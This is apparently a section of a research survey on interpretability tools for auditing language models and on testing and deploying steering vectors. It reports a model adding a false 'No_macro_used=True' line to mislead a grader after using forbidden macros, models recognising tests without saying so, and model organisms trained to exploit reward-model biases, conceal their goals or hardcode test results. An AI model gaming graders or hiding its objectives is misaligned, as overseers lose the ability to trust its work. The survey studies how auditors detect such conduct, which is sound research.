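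### Turning activations into sentences

To steer against evaluation awareness, an auditor must already suspect it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method for auditors who don't yet know what to look for. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces

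loss = average of ‖h − activation rebuilt from the description‖²

A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, but the loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model so that the text would start out readable. After the full training, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

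NLA descriptions often contain false details. For instance, when given a poem about a rabbit and a carrot, one NLA referred to lines that weren't in the prompt. General themes are more reliable than specific claims, especially if they recur across several tokens. The researchers therefore use NLAs to suggest explanations, then check those explanations by other means.

One such explanation helped researchers find faulty training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before anything in the user's message hinted at it. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated foreign prompts into English and left the replies untranslated. They searched the training data and found such examples.

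This is the clearest case here of an internal reading that pointed to something a developer could fix, although the published account doesn't describe the repair. The NLA may not have been necessary, since an engineer who saw Russian replies to English questions might well have searched the training data for the same mismatch.

In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer, and a separate analysis of its SAE features supported this. Someone reading only the conversation could have suspected deception, which would need a different fix, so the diagnosis was useful. However, the researchers don't report what Anthropic changed because of it.

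NLAs can also help reconstruct why a model did something forbidden, which Anthropic's interpretability team now treats as a priority. One of Mythos Preview's training tasks prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Its written reasoning didn't explain the line, but the NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader. A careful reader could have caught the false statement from the code alone, but the NLA added a possible motive, which is much harder to verify.

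### Measuring what a model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from each answer and counted the answer as showing awareness if the description of any of them referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

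Nobody knows the true rates, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, although some differences were small enough to be noise. Testers could therefore use the measure to compare two versions of a test. The percentages mean little on their own, since sampling more tokens would raise them. On one blackmail scenario, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, because the sample often missed the relevant passage.

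A much simpler method is to show the model its finished answer and ask whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model could lie, or could realize it was a test only afterwards, from clues it hadn't put together earlier. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither is evidence that the NLA is more accurate. Asking also takes far less compute, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads.

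### Finding a hidden objective

A fairer test of an auditing method uses a model with a flaw that the testers know about but the auditor doesn't. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one such model organism, which had a hidden goal, in March 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that examined the model found the goal.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a later version of this model organism, based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional research paper, which listed 52 biases that reward models (the scoring procedures in reinforcement learning) supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. To win, an auditor has to discover the common cause of these behaviors, which is that the model has learned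 about the supposed biases and exploits them; noticing individual behaviors, such as adding chocolate to recipes, is not enough.

In earlier rounds of the game, interpretability tools helped mainly by leading auditors back to the training data, so in the 2026 experiment the AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no access to that data. It won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools such as SAEs. The NLA helped it connect the odd behaviours to one cause, but didn't help it find many more of those behaviours.

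The NLA gave no benefit when the auditor could search the text from the first stage of training. The auditor often searched for "reward model" and found the documents about the fictional paper almost immediately. Developers usually have their own training data, so they should search it first. An NLA is more promising when the flaw doesn't come from a few identifiable documents, or when an outside auditor can't see the data.

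### Fifty-six models with secrets

A tool may work on a single model organism by luck, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. They took 14 behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and inventing citations, and trained each into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Half the models learned from conversations that showed the behaviour, and half from documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

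The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations per model for each tool. The table shows some of the results:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text without chat formatting, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
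| Writing the user's next message, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer whose opening is fixed, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Those three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most effective tools were all black-box. SAEs gave little benefit overall, and steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the auditor. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, white-box tools reduced success by three to four points on average.

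The comparison favours the black-box tools in one respect. The helper model wrote many varied prompts, and the auditor could give it a hint about what to explore. The SAEs and most other white-box tools read activations from a fixed set of 50 general questions. A model that praises only Anthropic researchers may show no sign of this in its activations or its answer when asked a general question. Running an SAE on the helper's prompts would have been a fairer test.

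A useful reading also doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. In one case, SAE features about criticism of government and AI regulation led the auditor to question the model about AI policy. The auditor then identified the model's bias against regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. But two of the black-box tools with a helper reached 15 of 16. In another case, the SAE highlighted features for programming-contest problems in a model that cheated by writing the expected test results into its code. The auditor asked general questions about programming and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might have used the same clue better.

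The models that flattered everyone did so in ordinary answers, and the auditor reliably noticed it by chatting with them. Our developer would therefore not need any of these tools to find flattery.

### When the model explains itself

An auditor with a white-box tool may succeed because of what she learned by talking to the model rather than because of the tool. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues separated these two effects by controlling what a model reveals about itself. They fine-tuned 720 copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy learned a hidden rule that used one to four of the ten facts it received. A third of the copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a confident but false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

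An AI auditor saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict that model's decisions in 90 new cases. In some conditions, the auditor also received the output of one interpretability tool. In the main black-box condition, the researchers wrote "yes, because" or "no, because" and let the model complete the sentence.

A formula shows when a tool can help:

gain in the best possible accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

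The quantity I measures how much the tool's output adds to what the auditor can already infer about the decision from the examples, the explanation and the new case. If a truthful explanation contains the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can improve an ideal auditor's prediction.

The results, as percentages of correct predictions, mostly fit this:

| What the auditor received besides the ten decisions | No explanation trained | Truthful | False |
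|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully. Otherwise, gradients were more useful. They measure how much a small change to each fact shifts the balance between "yes" and "no", so if changing the price shifts it and changing the colour doesn't, the price is probably in the rule. Gradients were particularly useful in relevance patching, a refined way of tracing how much each fact contributed to the decision.

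SAE features gave no reliable benefit, and Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason. Scores from the tools other than relevance patching mostly reflected which facts were present, and hardly depended on whether the model used them. Relevance patching scores varied mostly with whether the fact was part of the rule.

Another black-box method nearly matched relevance patching, the best tool. A simple program generated many rules that fitted the ten decisions and combined their votes on each new case. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, always within about three points of relevance patching. The program had an advantage because it was designed around the fact that every rule was a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. But its results show that the AI auditor hadn't made full use of the examples, so better reasoning about behaviour might provide part of the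 gain from looking inside. With only three examples, relevance patching beat the AI auditor alone by a larger margin, about ten points.

These models are tiny and their rules are artificial. Zhong and colleagues argue a tool that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed on a real audit. Their argument seems right for finding which facts drive a decision. It is less convincing for noticing an unexpected theme, such as the Russian language in Opus 4.6, which their test doesn't measure.

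### Interpretability researchers inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Goodfire, to assess its models. According to the company's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to examine models' internals, monitor training runs and help debug them. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

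This arrangement puts the people who read a model's internals close to the people who can change its training, but it gives outsiders less assurance. Mowshowitz says the work looks much like contracting for OpenAI, and that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. He also says the access falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The announcement describes a plan and doesn't report any fault Goodfire has found or any training run OpenAI has changed as a result.

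## How should an intervention be tested before it is deployed?

If an audit shows that her chatbot flatters its users, the developer still has to choose a remedy and find out whether it works. Orgad and colleagues propose that a white-box intervention should do better than prompting or fine-tuning, keep working when conditions change, and leave unrelated behaviour alone. They also ask for mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that if an explanation attributes a behaviour to one part of the network, changing that part should have the predicted effect. A company will also want to know what the intervention costs to run.

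### Deciding what counts as success

In their companion guide, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), Orgad and colleagues advise researchers to start with a problem instead of a method. "Reduce flattery" is too vague to test. The developer could define flattery as praise that an honest colleague wouldn't give, and specify that the test will decide which version of the chatbot answers customers next month. She also needs a scoring rule, as Hullman argues. It should include the smallest improvement worth having and the largest loss of accuracy she would accept. If she writes this down before testing, she can't later pick whichever measure favours her method.

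She then divides her conversations into a building set, a tuning set and a final set. She computes the vector or fine-tunes the model on the building set, chooses settings on the tuning set, and uses the final set once, to compare the finished versions. The final set should resemble real use. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, note that researchers have mostly studied steering vectors on multiple-choice and toy tasks.

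To test generalisation, she includes products, languages and conversation lengths that are missing from the other two sets, and reports the worst group's result as well as the average. If she is considering steering because users can get the model to ignore its prompt, she has some of the test users try to do this. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) reports that vectors trained to suppress a concept resisted jailbreaks that defeated prompts, so a test without such attacks could favour the wrong method.

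To test specificity, she runs every version on ordinary support questions and on harmful requests the model should refuse. She also steers with a random vector of the same length to check that any drop in flattery is specific to her vector.

Some interpretability tools are meant to help people make decisions, without changing the model. Orgad and colleagues propose measuring whether people make better decisions with such a tool, whether they understand its output, and whether that output stays stable when the input changes slightly.

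### How a comparison can mislead

Suppose the developer follows AxBench in trying 14 strengths but only one prompt. She tests each strength on a different set of 100 conversations, and every strength has a true flattery rate of 8%, the same as the prompt. By chance, the best of the 14 will show about 4% on average. If she reports that figure, she will claim to have halved the flattery when no strength actually does better than the prompt.

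Measuring the chosen strength again on the final set removes this illusion, but the comparison is still unfair to a prompt that she wrote in a minute and could have improved in an afternoon. She should therefore try a similar number of options for each method, such as 14 prompts, 14 strengths and 14 fine-tuning settings, and compare them all on the same tuning set. This takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write full answers at every setting. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* proposes shortening the search for a strength by predicting, before the model finishes its answer, whether steering will succeed.

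The judge can also create a false win, especially if the developer used the same language model to label the examples behind her vector. Suppose the prompted and steered versions both flatter in 10% of answers. The judge catches 90% of open praise but only 20% of quieter flattery, such as accepting a bad business plan. Under the prompt, the flattery is half open and half quiet, so the judge reports

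5% × 0.9 + 5% × 0.2 = 5.5%

The vector comes from replies that this judge labelled, so it mostly removes open praise. The steered version has 2% open praise and 8% quiet flattery, and the judge reports

2% × 0.9 + 8% × 0.2 = 3.4%

Steering appears to do better by two points, although both versions flatter equally often. A prompt tuned against the same judge could show the same false advantage.

She can reduce this risk by using a different model to grade the final set. But Wong and colleagues found that answers that misled the training judge also misled other judges, so people should also read a random sample from each version. They shouldn't know which method produced each answer, and the sample must include answers that the judge passed.

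### Eight per cent against six

Suppose she has done all this. On 500 separate test conversations for each version, the prompted model flatters in 40 answers (8%) and the steered model in 30 (6%). The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if she repeated the test with new conversations:

standard error = √(0.08 × 0.92 / 500 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 500) ≈ 0.016

The standard error of the difference is 1.6 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from steering being 1.2 points worse than the prompt to 5.2 points better. The test therefore doesn't establish that steering reduces flattery more than the prompt does. It also doesn't show that the two are equally effective, because a test this small would detect a true two-point difference only about a quarter of the time.

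If the rates stayed at 8% and 6%, a larger test would narrow the interval:

| Conversations per version | Standard error | 95% interval for steering's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6 points | −1.2 to 5.2 points |
| 1,250 | 1.0 | 0.0 to 4.0 |
| 2,550 | 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 to 3.0 |

With about 2,550 conversations per version, she would have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference. The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, so she would learn much less than the table suggests from five thousand variations on twenty customer questions.

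She could also give both versions the same 500 conversations. Suppose both flatter in 25 of them, only the prompted model flatters in 15, and only the steered model flatters in 5. The totals are still 40 and 30, but the standard error falls to 0.9 points and the interval becomes 0.3 to 3.7 points. Pairing helps because the two versions tend to flatter in the same conversations, and those cases cancel out.

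Suppose the prompted model answers 90% of factual support questions correctly and the steered model 88%. If both differences are real, in every 10,000 answers of each kind, steering removes about 200 flattering ones and adds about 200 wrong ones. A company whose customers act on the answers would probably keep the prompt.

But the loss of accuracy is just as uncertain. With 500 separate questions per version, its standard error is 2.0 points, so the true loss could be zero or more than five points. A developer who reports "no significant loss" from such a test hasn't ruled out a serious one. Software can grade factual questions with known answers, so she could use 5,000 per version and narrow the interval to about 0.8 to 3.2 points. If the most she would accept was a loss of half a point, she could then reject this steering setting. If she can't tell which version is better, the prompt is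 the sensible choice because it is easier to change and undo.

### Building a vector into the weights

If steering does win, an engineer has to make it run for thousands of users. The simplest case is a constant vector added at every token. Many networks already add a fixed list of numbers, called a bias, at the end of a block. If the feed-forward block computes Wk + b, the engineer replaces b with

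b' = b + αv

and the block's output changes by αv. With b = (0.1, 0, 0.2), v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = −4, the new bias is (−2.3, −3.2, 0.2). The residual stream then has the same values as if separate steering code had subtracted 4v after the layer. The model does no extra work, since it was adding a bias anyway. Some models, including Llama, normally have no bias there, so the engineer has to add one.

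Once a steering vector is part of a bias, it applies to every user, and to the user's tokens as well as the model's. You can't switch it off for a single request. A cap can't be part of a bias, because the size of its correction depends on the current activation. A condition such as "steer only when the user shares their own work" can't be part of a bias either.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a feed-forward block changes only what that block adds to the residual stream, while steering after the block acts on the whole sum, including what earlier layers added. In the paper's experiments, training both together worked better than training either alone, so the developer might add the combination to her list of candidates.

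### Steering some users and not others

Conditional or per-user steering needs hooks, pieces of code that the serving software runs at a chosen point in the network. A server combines tokens from many users' requests into one batch to use its processors efficiently, and the mix changes at every step. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in for the popular open-source serving program vLLM, therefore looks up which tokens belong to which request and adds the steering vector only to tokens from requests that specify it.

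Servers often save time by recording a sequence of operations on the graphics processor, called a CUDA graph, and replaying it without waiting for instructions from the main processor. A hook written in ordinary Python can also prevent this replay, forcing the server to issue each operation separately. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) avoids this by including the steering operations in the recorded graph, along with a table of which requests should use them.

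Other groups have measured the overhead with different tools. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, tested how steering a small model affects throughput, the number of tokens a server handles per second. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured the overhead of copying activations out of a model for probes and other monitors.

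| Measured by | Tool and task | Cost compared with no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues | OrigaMI, nine steering and monitoring programs, each run alone | 1.84% less throughput on average |
| Blum and colleagues | OrigaMI, steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2% more time per token |
| Blum and colleagues | NNsight, a research tool, same task | 154% more time per token |
| Blum and colleagues | TransformerLens, a research tool, same task | 443% more time per token |
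| Xu and colleagues | EasySteer, steering all 28 layers of a 1.5B model | 12.3% less throughput for short answers, 6.5% for long ones |
| Yu and colleagues | DMI-Lib, copying out activations | 0.4–6.8% in offline batches, about 6% on average in live serving |
| *vLLM-Lens* | Copying out one layer's activations from a 30B model | About 20% slower |

The models, hardware and workloads differ, and each group measured its own tool, so the table can't be used to rank the tools. It does show that steering with a fixed vector needn't slow a server much if the software is designed for serving. A developer who timed steering with a research tool might wrongly conclude that it was impractical.

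More complex methods slow the model down more. In Blum and colleagues' tests, running an SAE at one layer raised the time per token by 2.6–9.1%, and running SAEs at five layers raised it by 13.5–42.8%. SAEs also take up memory that the server could use for more requests. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) describes a method that computes a new correction for each token, and predicts that, even after optimisation, it would add about 25–30% to the time per token in a 2-billion-parameter model and 18–22% in a 9-billion-parameter one.

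A prompt adds overhead too, because the server has to store intermediate results for its tokens. A 100-token instruction takes up about 2.5% as much of this memory as a 4,096-token conversation, while a steering vector takes almost none. Wu argues that this saving alone is too small to justify steering, since the instruction's share is negligible in long conversations.

Servers can often store those results once and reuse them for everyone. According to a thread on vLLM's forum, *Exposing KV cache for recomposition / reuse beyond prefix caching?*, vLLM does this when two requests begin with exactly the same text. Per-user steering makes this harder. If the vector acts on the system prompt at layer 15, the results from later layers differ from the unsteered ones even though the text is identical, so with ten steering strengths the server would have to process and store the same prompt ten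 times. Steering only the tokens the model writes would avoid this for the system prompt but may work less well. Blum and colleagues' system can't yet apply different interventions to requests that share stored results.

Hooks make it easier to introduce a change gradually. An engineer can apply a steering vector to 5% of requests, compare them with the rest, and turn the vector off if complaints rise. Blum and colleagues can turn an intervention on or off without restarting the server. A restart takes 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and interrupts every conversation.

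The final test should run on the same software that will serve customers, because installing a monitor can alter what the model writes. In a small Qwen model, Yu and colleagues found that copying out activations left the output identical in most places, but copying some of the attention block's internal values changed it slightly.

### Rechecking after every update

Vectors and probes are fitted to one model's activations, and further training changes those activations. The flattery probe has w = (4, 0, 0) and b = −12. Plain replies averaged (1, 2, 1) and scored −8, while flattering ones averaged (5, 2, 1) and scored 8. Suppose an update moves the averages to (3.5, 2, 1) and (7.5, 2, 1). The direction still separates the two kinds of reply, but the average plain reply now scores 2, so the probe would flag it as flattery. Changing b to −22 restores the original average scores. If the update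 had also rotated the direction, the developer would have to retrain the probe. A cap's threshold can become wrong in the same way.

A steering vector may keep some of its effect after the model is updated. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improved mathematical reasoning and swapped them between related versions of a model. In three groups of models, a vector trained on the chat or mathematics version gave the base model 28 to 74% of the improvement it got from its own vector. An old vector is therefore a reasonable starting point after an update, but its earlier test results no longer apply.

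Fine-tuning can undo the effect of a steering vector even when the vector is built into the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested models with built-in steering by retraining all their weights, which the paper considers the worst case for steering. Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, yet in some cases much of the original behaviour returned. The models seemed to have developed other ways of producing it. An engineer who only checked that the edit was still in the weights would have missed this. The paper recommends testing the behaviour again after fine-tuning and, where hooks are available, steering at run time so that someone can recompute the vector.

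The developer should keep the contrasting examples, the tuning procedure and the test conversations, and use them again whenever the model changes. She should also retest after a change to the chat format, because whether a steering vector works can depend on the choice of formatting token. A prompt needs retesting too, since a new model may follow the same instruction differently, but unlike a vector it doesn't have to be extracted again.

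### When customers can't reach the activations

All of this assumes that the developer has access to the model's weights or activations. If her company rents a closed model, she normally only exchanges text with it. She can tune the prompt and run a text classifier on the answers, and some providers also sell fine-tuning. She depends on the provider to steer or probe the model.

In 2026, the best-documented uses of internals in closed models are those the providers run themselves, such as probes that screen requests. Customers may benefit from these uses, but a provider's probe for cyberattacks doesn't give them a way to reduce flattery. A provider could compute a flattery vector and offer it as a setting without revealing any activations. It would have to limit the setting's range, since steering can also weaken a model's safeguards, and repeat the tests for every setting and every new model.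 It would also face the caching problem if customers chose different strengths.

Open-weight models give customers much more control. *NNsight and NDIF* describes tools that let researchers run experiments on the internals of large open models over a shared remote service, so they don't need their own hardware. For deployed models, *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that adds probes and steering to vLLM, which doesn't normally let users read or change activations. Users write a separate configuration file for each model and task, and can change the steering settings for a single request. Ko and colleagues say the plug-in slows the model only a little, but they give no figures.

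IBM's own publication, IBM Think, describes how the company's tool could help a hypothetical bank whose customised open model recommends a rival's similarly named product 1% of the time. The bank would upload the faulty answers, find the connections responsible and apply a fix. But a filter that checks product names against a list might solve the problem with less effort.

Model size is no longer much of an obstacle. Using vLLM-Lens, researchers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 examples with Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes on a GPU cluster. But a developer who switches from a closed model to an open one so that she can steer it has also changed the model, so her final comparison should include the closed model with her best prompt. A two-point reduction in flattery is a poor reason to switch if the closed model answers five percentage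 points more of her customers' questions correctly.
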